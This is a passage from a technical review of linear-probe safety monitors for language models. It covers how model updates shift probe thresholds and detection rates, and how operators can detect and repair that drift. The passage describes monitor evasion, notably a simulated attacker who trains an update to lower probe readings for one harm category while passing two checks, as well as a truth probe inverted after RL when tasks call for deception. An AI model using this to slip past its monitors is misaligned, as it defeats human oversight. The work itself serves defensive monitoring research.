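| Second group, all | 63 | 90.5% | 73.0% |
| Second group, moved | 22 | 77.3% | 40.9% |

The result for all 63 cells overstates how well the model predicts change, because 41 of them barely moved and a prediction of no change would have succeeded there too. The model failed in five of the 22 cells that moved. It still did much better than a prediction based only on the shift in the average reading, so an operator who corrects only for that shift would often remain far from the intended rate.

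The statistical model explains a change after the fact. It computes the false positive rate on a set of benign prompts from the mean and standard deviation of those same prompts' scores, so an operator would first need to run them through the updated model. It also leaves out harmful prompts, so it cannot be used to tell whether the monitor now misses more of them.

### Safety training compared with general training

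Released updates differ in too many ways to isolate what changes the readings. Shire and Kim therefore fine-tuned one base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, with LoRA on three public datasets: Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, which are meant to make models safer. They trained on each for 25, 100 and 400 steps, then applied the original probe and its 1% threshold.

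After training on Alpaca, the false positive rate was typically off target by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, averaged over layers. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, it was off by a factor of roughly 5 to 10. The detection rate at the layer chosen for the probe rose by 3 to 4 percentage points with Alpaca and by 11 to 27 with PKU-SafeRLHF, so both benign and harmful readings had gone up. HH-harmless had an even larger effect at 25 steps, but its conversations included some of the test prompts, so PKU-SafeRLHF is the cleaner comparison.

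For all three datasets, the error was largest after only 25 steps of fine-tuning, so an operator can't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless to a monitor.

The geometry suggests why the two kinds of training differed. Shire and Kim measured how far the average benign activation moved, in units that give each entry a standard deviation of 1, and in what direction. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, it had moved 51 units at a cosine of 0.041 to the probe's direction, which is nearly a right angle. But the component along that direction is the product of the two:

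51 × 0.041 ≈ 2.1

For Alpaca, the movement was 29 units at a cosine of −0.0013, or about −0.04 along the probe's direction. Only this small part of each movement affected the probe's output. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They do not claim to have shown the cause, and they trained only once for each combination of dataset and length.

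This fits Duan's finding that refusal training left refusal-compliance probes comparatively stable. Duan measured only ranking, so safety fine-tuning could look harmless in such a test and still cause many false alarms at a fixed threshold.

### Carrying a probe to a model's successors

Developers often build several models from one base, so a probe that worked on all of them would save a lot of labelling. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to an instruction-tuned version of its base model and to a distilled version, which had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a set of prompts from other sources.

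The ranking held even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If that rotation were the only change and both groups formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions the probes do not read. Directions built from properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

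The fixed cutoff held up less well than the ranking. At the default cutoff, a predicted probability of one half, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. False alarms therefore increased under conditions in which Tsatsos judged the probes reusable by AUROC. The cutoff was never set to produce a particular false positive rate, so these figures do not show how a threshold set for a 1% rate would have behaved.

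*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that simulated drift of about one degree reduced a safety classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, the level of guessing, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. Real updates rotated activations much further but did little damage, so the angle alone does not predict the damage. Simulations of this kind are therefore a poor guide to how often released updates break a probe.

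Direct reuse of a probe seems to depend on the models sharing an ancestor. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between a Llama and a Mistral model, which were trained independently but have the same number of layers and activation length. The probes performed at chance. To address this, they trained probes on each activation's angles to a fixed set of reference examples. These probes also lost less AUROC than ordinary ones after refusal fine-tuning, at most 0.042 on the smaller model and 0.012 on the larger.

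Between independently trained models, the new probes kept 85% of their above-chance AUROC on a safety task, but detection at a fixed false positive rate fell more. In a related test, probes predicted whether a model would judge its own answer safe. On a new model, their AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, and detection at a 10% false positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. The 76.0% rate is for a threshold suited to the new model, so an old threshold could do worse.

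Aligning two models' activations more closely does not guarantee that a probe will transfer better between them. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared ways of aligning one model's activations with another's using unlabelled text. Flexible mappings matched the activations on that text more closely than rigid rotations did, but probes transferred with them performed worse. Probes based on the difference of class means transferred best, matching or beating logistic regression.

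An update can also change what the model does, which may change what a probe's readings mean. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses a truth probe whose AUROC was 0.261, well below chance, after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct task outcomes and never trained the model to evade the probe. Developers usually fit such probes on examples where the task calls for a truthful answer, so the probe could have learned to detect either the true answer or the answer the task prescribes. When the task later calls for deception, the two answers are opposites, so the AUROCs for detecting them must add up to 1. The same readings that score 0.261 for the true answer would score 0.739 for the prescribed one. Resetting the threshold can't show which one the probe learned, because the training labels were the same for both.

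## How can an operator tell that readings have shifted?

An operator can find most changes in the false positive rate by running stored benign prompts through the updated model. To check whether the monitor now misses more harmful prompts, the operator needs prompts already labeled as harmful. Live traffic is easier to collect than either set, but the operator learns much less from it because nobody knows how much of it is harmful.

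### Re-scoring stored benign prompts

The simplest check is to score the calibration prompts with the new model and count how many reach the old threshold. If 10 of 1,000 reached it before the update and 34 do now, the false positive rate has risen from 1% to about 3.4%. The operator needs the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, but doesn't need new labels.

The number of false alarms depends on a handful of prompts, so modest changes are hard to tell from chance. With a true rate of 1%, a fresh set of 1,000 benign prompts will usually set off between 4 and 17 alarms. Shire and Kim tested whether each updated model missed its target rate by more than the old model's sampling error. On one dataset, two of seven updates clearly did at a 1% target, and six did at a 5% target. Differences in hardware matter far less. When they ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor,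 the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

Gao calculates that certifying a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent benign cases, none of which sets off the alarm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The same calculation gives 299 cases for a 1% rate.

Another method uses all the benign readings instead of only the few near the threshold. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check takes the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' readings before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁). It treats both sets as bell curves and compares the shares above the threshold T:

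estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises a flag if the estimated false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. Suppose the threshold T is 2.33, and an update moves the mean of the readings from 0 to 0.3 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.1. The estimated false positive rate rises from 1% to about 3.3%, so the check raises a flag.

Shire and Kim compared this check with several others on the base-model updates described earlier, using 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They called a combination damaged if the false positive rate on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

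| Check | What it compares | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | Mean and spread of benign readings | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count | Benign readings at or above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Whole distribution of benign readings | 97% | 54% |
| AUROC rule | Ranking of labelled harmful and benign prompts | 2% | 100% |

Estimating the rate and counting alarms worked about equally well, so an operator can start with the count, which makes no assumption about the shape of the readings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It detected slightly more of the damage but also flagged almost half of the harmless updates, because it responds to changes anywhere in the readings, including far below the threshold. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations is typically enough to trigger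 the test with 1,000 readings on each side and a 5% significance level, but it would raise a 1% false positive rate to only about 1.5%.

The AUROC rule, based on Duan's criteria, flagged just two of the 156 combinations, even though it needs more labels than the other checks.

The estimated-rate check did worse in some settings. For the update from Qwen2.5 base to Instruct, it found only about one of the three damaged layers. When Shire and Kim added a constant to every reading, the check still flagged 95% of the damaged cases but cleared only 57% of the undamaged ones.

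Both benign checks measure the false-alarm rate on stored prompts, which may differ from the rate on live traffic. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on benign prompts from a prompt-injection dataset flagged 27% of the safe prompts in XSTest, even with a probe trained for the same model. This mismatch existed from the start, so re-scoring the first set after an update would not have revealed it.

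### Comparing old and new readings case by case

If the operator keeps each prompt's old reading, a straight-line fit can show what kind of change has occurred:

new reading = intercept + slope × old reading + residual

The intercept is the predicted new reading for a case whose old reading was 0. The slope is how much the predicted new reading changes when the old one rises by 1. The residuals are the distances of individual cases from the line, and their typical size is the scatter.

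The table shows how four changes affect the readings for six prompts. Before the changes, the readings were −1, 0 and 1 for the three benign prompts and 2, 3 and 4 for the three harmful ones. Scatter is the square root of the average squared residual.

| Change | New benign readings | New harmful readings | Intercept | Slope | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
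| Rescaling by 0.8 | −0.8, 0, 0.8 | 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Noise in all readings | 0, −2, 2 | 1, 5, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Harmful readings fall by 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −0.23 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

A shift changes only the intercept, and a rescaling changes only the slope. In both cases the points stay on a line, so a new threshold can restore every decision. In the last two rows the points leave the line and the two classes overlap, so no threshold can separate them.

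A slope below 1 does not prove that the readings have shrunk, because it combines two things:

slope = correlation × (new standard deviation / old standard deviation)

Suppose an update reshuffles the benign readings so that their correlation with the old ones is 0.8, but leaves their mean and spread unchanged. A line fitted to the new readings against the old has a slope of 0.8, as it would if the update had shrunk every reading by 20%. But if both sets of readings follow the same normal distribution, the false positive rate is unchanged, although the monitor now flags different prompts. An operator can tell this case from a true rescaling by the scatter around the line.

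Scatter shows that cases have changed order, but not whether detection has become worse. In the artificial data that Varshney used to test known distortions, strengthening the activations by 50% along the main direction gave a slope of 1.39 with some scatter. AUROC rose from 0.804 to 0.825, so an operator would have been wrong to treat that scatter as damage.

The slope can also understate how much a signal has weakened. When Varshney reduced that direction to 60% of its strength, the slope was 0.69 rather than 0.6, because the direction supplied only 78.4% of the variance in the score and the rest did not change (1 − 0.784 × 0.4 = 0.686). Adding a shift to this reduction changed neither the slope nor the scatter, so only the intercept could reveal the shift.

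If a monitor reads generated text, both models should process the same stored response, because differences in wording would add scatter unrelated to the probe. Regression also serves a different purpose from the refinement test for sparse autoencoders, which detects shrinkage but not whether the amount of shrinkage has changed since calibration.

### Harmful prompts kept in reserve

In the last row of the table, the benign readings are identical before and after the update. A count of benign alarms, an estimate from the mean and spread of the benign readings, and a regression on benign prompts alone would all show no change. But with a threshold of 1.5, the monitor caught all three harmful prompts before the update and catches only one after it.

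Updating a model can lower a probe's detection rate even when its false positive rate stays the same. At a 1% false positive rate measured on the updated model, Duan's probes lost a median of 10 percentage points of detection for harmful requests and 12 for high-stakes situations, across all the types of update tested. The median drops in AUROC were only 0.024 and 0.014. Benign prompts could not have revealed the lost detection, because the false positive rate was 1% both before and after the update.

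To measure detection directly, an operator can keep a set of labelled harmful prompts out of training and calibration, score them after each update, and count how many reach the threshold. Small sets leave wide margins:

| Reserved prompts | Caught | Measured TPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 76% | 63% to 86% |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 66% to 82% |

Scoring the same prompts before and after an update makes a drop easier to confirm than these intervals suggest. Suppose the number of prompts caught falls from 75 to 65 out of 100. If 10 prompts fell below the threshold and none rose above it, chance would produce a result this one-sided about 0.2% of the time. If 20 fell below and 10 rose above, chance would produce a result at least this uneven about 10% of the time. Operators should therefore record which prompts crossed the threshold, as well as the total caught.

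Reserved prompts can also expose deliberate tampering. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and trains the model to lower the probe's readings for one category of harm. In one of the three targeted categories, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Scoring 47 to 99 reserved prompts per category exposed all three of those models, as well as every other strongly attacked model that had lost this much detection.

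That result probably overstates how well the reserved-prompt check works, because Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it. The check also measured the size of the loss only roughly, to within a factor of 1.5 in five of nine cases. It protects only the categories it includes, and only while the attacker doesn't know the prompts.

Even without an attacker, results on one set of harmful prompts may not apply to another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from OR-Bench on the base models they were trained for. A reserved set should therefore include recent examples of each kind of misuse the monitor is meant to catch, with enough of each to measure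 separately.

### Why similar activations are weak evidence

These checks are needed even when the old and new models have nearly the same activations. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a common measure of similarity, compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another and equals 1 when the arrangements match. In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, Shire and Kim found that CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer they tested, yet the probe's false positive rate more than tripled.

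CKA can't detect a uniform shift in activations, because it subtracts each model's average activation before comparing the models. If every activation moves by the same amount, CKA stays at exactly 1, even if the shift pushes many benign prompts over the threshold.

Cosine similarity between old and new activations can miss a shift that affects a probe, because it depends on thousands of directions and the probe uses only one. For example, activations with 4,096 independent entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a typical length of 64. Moving them 1.3 units along the probe's direction raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 15%, but the cosine similarity is still about 0.9998.

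Low similarity between probe directions can also be misleading. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* moved probes between models to distinguish types of mathematics problem. The transferred and newly trained probes had a cosine of only about 0.13, yet the transferred probes kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC. In Tsatsos's tests, the size of a rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, which ranged from −0.011 to +0.010 for the five largest rotations and was +0.006 and +0.027 for the two smallest. Scoring prompts is a more reliable way to find a failure, although comparing directions may help to explain it.

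### What live traffic can show

The share of live traffic that a monitor flags depends on three unknown quantities. If π is the share of prompts that are harmful, then

share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

The same number of alarms can therefore come from many combinations of rates of misuse, detection and false alarms. In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, the monitor flags 75 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones. If it stopped detecting harmful prompts, the daily total would fall from 10,074 to 9,999. Random variation changes the total by about 100 from day to day, so the operator would not notice the drop.

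A large rise in false alarms is easier to see. If the false positive rate doubled, the daily total of alarms would reach about 20,000. But roughly 13,000 extra harmful prompts would have the same effect, and so could a change in what ordinary users ask about. The total still limits how high the false positive rate can be, since false alarms can't outnumber all alarms. If little of the overall traffic is harmful and a monitor flags 1% of it, the false positive rate can't be much above 1%.

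An operator who reviews flagged prompts can count the false alarms, but not the harmful prompts the monitor missed. In the example, the 25 missed prompts are among about 990,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer picking unflagged prompts at random would have to read about 40,000, on average, to find a harmful one.

More detailed signals can detect some changes that alarm counts miss. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitored Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies exchanges as safe or unsafe. They trained probes on its activations to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong. Their system added up this evidence over time and raised an alarm when likely errors became more frequent than in clean traffic.

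One experiment mixed a new category of harm into recorded traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. The detection system caught each of the ten categories tested in all ten runs, at a median share of 11.5% of traffic. By then, roughly 420 exchanges from the new category would already have arrived. A simpler Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores also detected the new category in every run, at a median share of 13.4%.

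Sandoval and Topcu's system detected shifts earlier than the simpler test but raised more false alarms. On clean traffic, it raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs (15.6%, 95% interval 8.8% to 24.7%), while the simpler test raised none. Neither result suggests that such signals would reveal misuse as rare as one prompt in 10,000.

Updating the reference traffic, which defines what counts as normal, can also cause an operator to miss later shifts. In a further experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced harm categories one at a time, adding each to the reference traffic after repairing the probes. Two later campaigns raised no alarm because the reference already contained so much harmful material that adding more barely changed the signal.

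Live prompts are more informative when the operator runs the same sample through both the old and the new model. Any difference between the two sets of readings must then come from the update, because a change in user behaviour would affect both equally. The sample also gives the operator recent prompts for the regression described above, but without labels the operator still can't tell how many harmful prompts the monitor now misses.

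## Which corrections restore the threshold?

Setting a new threshold on benign prompts, scored with the updated model, reliably returns the false positive rate to its target but doesn't always restore the old detection rate. If an update has made harmful and benign readings overlap more, no threshold can separate them, and the operator has to change how the monitor reads the activations. The operator then has to set another threshold, because that change moves the readings again.

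Shire and Kim compared three repairs that keep the probe's weights and need no new labels. They tested each one on the nine comparisons in which the update starts from a base model. The table shows the false positive rate after each repair, divided by the 1% target, so a value of 1 means the rate equals the target.

| Repair | Prompts used for the repair | FPR ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
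| New threshold | Fresh benign prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| Matching ranks | Live traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98–1.09 |
| Matching ranks | Live traffic, harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31 |
| Re-standardising | Training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01–1.71 |
| Re-standardising | Live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7–24.4 |

### A new threshold from benign prompts

The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe and sorts the scores. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the new threshold is again the tenth-highest score. Nothing else in the monitor changes. The method also worked when Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, although they checked only that the false-positive rate came within a factor of two of its target.

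Even with a new threshold, detection can end up lower than before the update. In the Mistral update from base to Instruct, detection of harmful prompts fell from 40% before the update to 35% with the new threshold on one dataset, and from 71% to 63% on the second. The update had slightly weakened the signal, which changing the threshold can't undo. In the other seven comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

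Those nine comparisons don't include the later Mistral update that halved detection from 74% to 37%. Lowering the threshold should recover most of that loss. If benign and harmful readings follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold by 0.94 standard deviations, the same amount that benign readings fell, would raise detection to about 72%.

### Matching ranks on live traffic

An operator without stored benign prompts can reset the threshold using unlabelled traffic. If the old threshold flagged the top 1.4% of recent traffic, the operator sets the new one to flag the top 1.4% after the update. Shire and Kim call this quantile transfer.

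The method fixes the share of all prompts, including harmful ones, that the monitor flags. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and the monitor flags 40% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the benign ones. It flags 400 harmful and 990 benign prompts, or 1,390 in total. If 5,000 of the next 100,000 prompts are harmful, the matched threshold still flags 1,390. Even if every flagged prompt were harmful, the monitor would catch only 28% of the harmful prompts.

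Measured detection rates were just below this ceiling. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection fell to 21–23% on one dataset and to about 32% on the other, where the probe was already stronger. At a harmful share of 25%, detection was below 7% in every case. The monitor therefore misses the largest share of misuse when misuse is most common, even though the number of alarms stays steady.

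An operator who can still run the old model can avoid this by scoring the same sample of traffic with both models, because the share of harmful traffic is then the same for both.

### Re-standardising the activations

Re-standardising means using the updated model to recompute the averages and standard deviations that standardise a probe's inputs, while keeping the probe's weights and threshold unchanged. In Shire and Kim's tests on one dataset, updating only the averages achieved about 76% of the improvement from updating both.

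The prompts used to recompute the standardisation constants have to contain the same mix of harmful and benign cases as the original training data. Suppose an activation has a single entry that averages 0 on benign prompts and 3 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If half the training data is harmful, the overall average is 1.5 and the overall standard deviation is 1.8, so a threshold at a raw value of 2.33 becomes (2.33 − 1.5) / 1.8 = 0.46 after standardising. If the operator then recomputes the constants on benign prompts alone, the average becomes 0 and the standard deviation 1, but the threshold stays at 0.46, so 32% of benign prompts exceed it instead of 1%.

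Real probes spread the difference between the classes over thousands of entries, but the error is in the same direction. When 1% of traffic was harmful, the repaired monitor flagged roughly five to ten times its target on one dataset and more than twenty times on the other. It did worse than the unrepaired monitor in eight of the nine comparisons. Using the original training prompts avoids the problem, and their labels are already known.

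### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

Realignment is meant for updates that have turned the activations away from the probe's direction. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations h and h′, and then fits a matrix A that makes A h′ as close as possible to h. The monitor reads

r = w · (A h′) + b

This correction needs no labels. It also adds no computation when the probe runs, because w · (A h′) equals (Aᵀw) · h′, which is an ordinary linear probe with weights Aᵀw.

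Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, update, probe and layer. The probe had degraded enough to need repair in 111 of them, and realignment succeeded in all 111. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The probes got much worse when Duan used random rotations or paired each activation with one from a different prompt, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

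Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on 27 updates and fine-tunes. One was a general linear map fitted with a penalty on large entries (ridge regression), and the other was restricted to rotations and reflections (Procrustes). At the old threshold, the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the general map and in 13 with the restricted map.

The two studies measured different things. Duan counted a repair as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and recovered to 0.90 would pass. Under the bell-curve assumption, its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate would have fallen from 50% to 19% and recovered only to 30%. Most of Duan's probes recovered far more than the minimum, but even when the ranking recovers completely,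 the readings may still have shifted relative to the old threshold. Shire and Kim's probes had lost almost no AUROC, so realignment had little to repair and could still disturb the false positive rate.

The general map may have done worse because a least-squares fit produces predictions that vary less than the values it predicts. If the mapped readings have a correlation of 0.9 with the old ones, their standard deviation is 0.9 times the original, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 0.5% of benign prompts instead of 1%. The ranking is unaffected if both classes shrink alike. A rotation preserves lengths and so avoids most of this shrinkage. Consistent with this explanation, changes in the mean and spread of benign readings accounted for the flag rate to within a factor of 1.5 after every rotation, but in only 56% to 63% of the cases where Shire and Kim applied the general map to released updates.

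In either case, the operator can set a new threshold on benign prompts after fitting the map, which restores the false-positive rate however the map changed it. Realignment is worth doing only when the probe has become less accurate at ranking prompts. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous submission *Fighting the Drift* found that aligned probes sometimes did worse than the frozen probe, so an operator should compare the two on stored labelled prompts before switching.

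### Retraining the probe

The most thorough repair is to run the labelled training prompts through the updated model and fit a new probe. This usually recovers almost all of the lost ranking accuracy, as Duan found with retrained probes. Refitting does little to improve a ranking that is still intact. In Shire and Kim's tests, it changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002, even though the old threshold's false positive rate was off target.

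Retraining takes less work for probes that read prompts than for probes that read responses, because the prompts and their labels stay the same when the model changes. An updated model writes different responses, and somebody has to label them.

A retrained probe has its own scale, so the threshold set for the old probe no longer applies. The same is true when an operator replaces a sparse autoencoder with one trained without shrinkage.

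### Probes that read angles

A different approach is to build a probe that needs less repair. The portable probes of Bakker and Louizos don't read activation entries at all. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g, do the same for a few hundred reference examples g₁, g₂, and so on, and use the angles between them as the probe's inputs:

θᵢ = arccos( g · gᵢ / (‖g‖ ‖gᵢ‖) )

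The process loses very little information. On two safety datasets, these probes had AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on the model they were trained on, compared with 0.965 and 0.886 for ordinary probes.

The better stability of angle-based probes after refusal training depends on how the probes are built. When Bakker and Louizos computed the angles one layer at a time, the probes for the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.065 to 0.130 of AUROC after fine-tuning, more than ordinary probes did. Using cosines instead of angles roughly doubled the AUROC loss on the 3-billion-parameter model. Running the reference examples through the updated model gave no consistent benefit, even though doing so would cancel out a rotation of all activations. On the smaller model, it raised the AUROC loss from about 0.035 to about 0.06 in the two cases with the most training examples, so keeping the original reference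 vectors was safer.

Moving such a probe to an unrelated model is riskier. One set of probes predicted whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct. When moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they had an AUROC of 0.524, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.785. The model's activations contained the information, but the transferred probes didn't detect it, so a portable probe still needs to be tested on labelled examples from the new model. It also needs a new threshold, since Bakker and Louizos didn't measure the false positive rate at an old one.

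### Calibrating the whole curve at each release

Some operators use several thresholds on one score, such as one to block, one to alert a reviewer and one to log. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco method that resets all of them at once. At each release, the developer scores a large benign sample, sorts the scores and fits a curve to them. The curve converts any raw score to the false positive rate that a threshold at that score would have. A fixed table then converts that rate to a calibrated score.

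If a 1% rate corresponds to a raw reading of 2.33 before an update and 2.8 after it, both readings become a calibrated score of 0.3, so a rule that raises an alert at 0.3 doesn't need to change. The conversion preserves the order of the readings (apart from ties), so it is equivalent to setting a new threshold at every point of the curve and can't improve a poor ranking.

Berlin tested the method on a classifier for credit card fraud, fitting the curve on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on 139,315 others.

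| Calibrated score | Intended FPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The last figure is based on 13 flagged transactions, and its 95% interval is 0.005% to 0.016%. The test used one classifier and one split of the data, so it is evidence that the calibration is accurate, but not that it stays accurate over many releases or works for language models.

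Accuracy at strict rates takes a lot of data. Berlin's rule of thumb for estimating a false positive rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence, is

n ≈ 4 / (r² p)

To know a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value, an operator needs about 6,400 benign cases. A 0.1% rate takes 64,000.

### Guaranteeing a maximum false positive rate

Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores targets a false positive rate of 1%, but by chance the true rate will be above 1% almost half the time. An operator who has promised not to exceed 1% needs a stricter rule for choosing the threshold.

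Gao uses one that makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. Let m be the number of independent benign cases, α the highest acceptable false positive rate and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The threshold goes at the k-th highest score, where k is the largest number that satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k − 1) C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(m−i) ≤ δ

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from m. The sum is the probability that fewer than k of the m cases fall among the top α of all benign scores. The k-th highest score is too low only when this happens. The monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold, so ties can't break the guarantee.

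The minimum sample follows from setting k = 1, which places the threshold at the highest benign score and gives the strictest rule available. The condition becomes

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

For a 5% rate and 95% confidence, this gives the minimum of 59 cases mentioned earlier. With 58 cases, even the highest score has a 5.1% chance of being too low a threshold, which is above the 5% allowed, so no threshold qualifies. A 10% rate requires 29 cases at the same confidence.

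Meeting only the minimum lowers detection, because a threshold at the highest score is usually much stricter than necessary. The table applies the rule to a 1% limit with 95% confidence. Its detection rates are for the earlier example, in which harmful readings average three standard deviations above benign ones and a threshold that flags exactly 1% of benign readings catches 75% of harmful ones.

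| Benign cases | Threshold | Average true FPR | Detection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 73% |

More calibration data therefore improves detection even though the probe stays the same.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases are independent and come from the same population as the benign cases the monitor will score. Ten attempts at one agent task count as one case. The AgentDojo threshold came with 95% confidence that it would flag less than 8.9% of cases, but it flagged 18.7% of Gao's test cases. *VoteAlign* (2026), which applies the same rule to a detector of manipulated images, also limits its guarantee to the population that supplied the calibration scores.

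*Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets thresholds for jailbreak detectors using either 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, or messages from real users, and checks each threshold on further prompts from the same source. Meeting the target on Dolly is therefore weak evidence that a detector will meet it on real messages, and 200 cases are too few to guarantee a 1% rate on either source. Operators also need to protect their reference data from tampering, since all of these corrections depend on it.

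### Guarantees for monitors that run continuously

For monitors that check a response or a task step by step, Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and offer guarantees of two strengths. The weaker one keeps the false alarm rate below the target on average over possible calibration sets. With n safe sequences, the threshold may flag as many as satisfy

(number flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

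With 100 safe sequences and a 5% target, the weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, lets the threshold flag four of the sequences. The stronger guarantee holds for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 5%. Schirmer and colleagues use a different formula for the stronger guarantee, but under Gao's rule the threshold could flag only one of the 100. The weaker guarantee can work with 19 sequences, while the stronger one needs 59. An operator who will calibrate once and rely on the result for months has more reason to want the stronger guarantee, because the weaker one can hold on average even if the operator's own calibration set gives a bad threshold.

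Neither version guarantees that the monitor will catch anything. In one experiment, monitors were used to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with a target false alarm rate of about 30%. Monitors that used scores from a model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. Monitors that used the probabilities the solving model had assigned to its own words caught about half.

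The same method can limit missed detections instead. The operator takes labelled unsafe sequences and chooses the strictest threshold that misses no more than the target share of them, with the same correction for sample size. In tests on the mathematics problems, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but low limits led to many false alarms.

In the bell-curve example, lowering the threshold to miss fewer harmful cases also flags more benign ones. A threshold of 1.36 limits misses to 5% but flags 8.8% of benign cases, while a threshold of 0.67 limits misses to 1% but flags 25%. On a service with a million benign prompts a day, those rates would produce 88,000 and 250,000 daily false alarms, respectively. Keeping misses at 5% and false alarms at 1% would require a better signal, with harmful readings averaging about four standard deviations above benign ones instead of three.

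A limit on misses is also less reliable than a limit on false alarms. It requires unsafe calibration cases that resemble future misuse, and Berlin points out that malicious inputs change quickly as attackers adapt, while benign ones stay comparatively stable. A threshold that misses 5% of last year's attacks may therefore miss far more of this year's.

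## Can a second monitor make up for a biased first one?

A second monitor can catch what a biased probe misses only if it receives those cases. It doesn't receive them in the arrangement that uses the least compute, because the probe's output determines which prompts go to the stronger monitor.

### Cascades and parallel monitors

In a cascade, the second monitor examines only what the first one flags, so the cascade catches a harmful prompt only if both monitors flag it. If a probe flags 75% of harmful prompts and the second monitor recognises 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%. If distorted readings cut the probe's detection rate to 54%, as shrinking every reading by 20% did in the earlier bell-curve example, the cascade catches 0.54 × 0.90 = 48.6%. Even a perfect second monitor would raise that only to 54%.

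In a parallel arrangement, both monitors read every prompt and either can flag it. A harmful prompt goes undetected only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens for 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% of harmful prompts, or 4.6% with the distorted probe. The distortion therefore reduces detection by about two percentage points, compared with 19 in the cascade.

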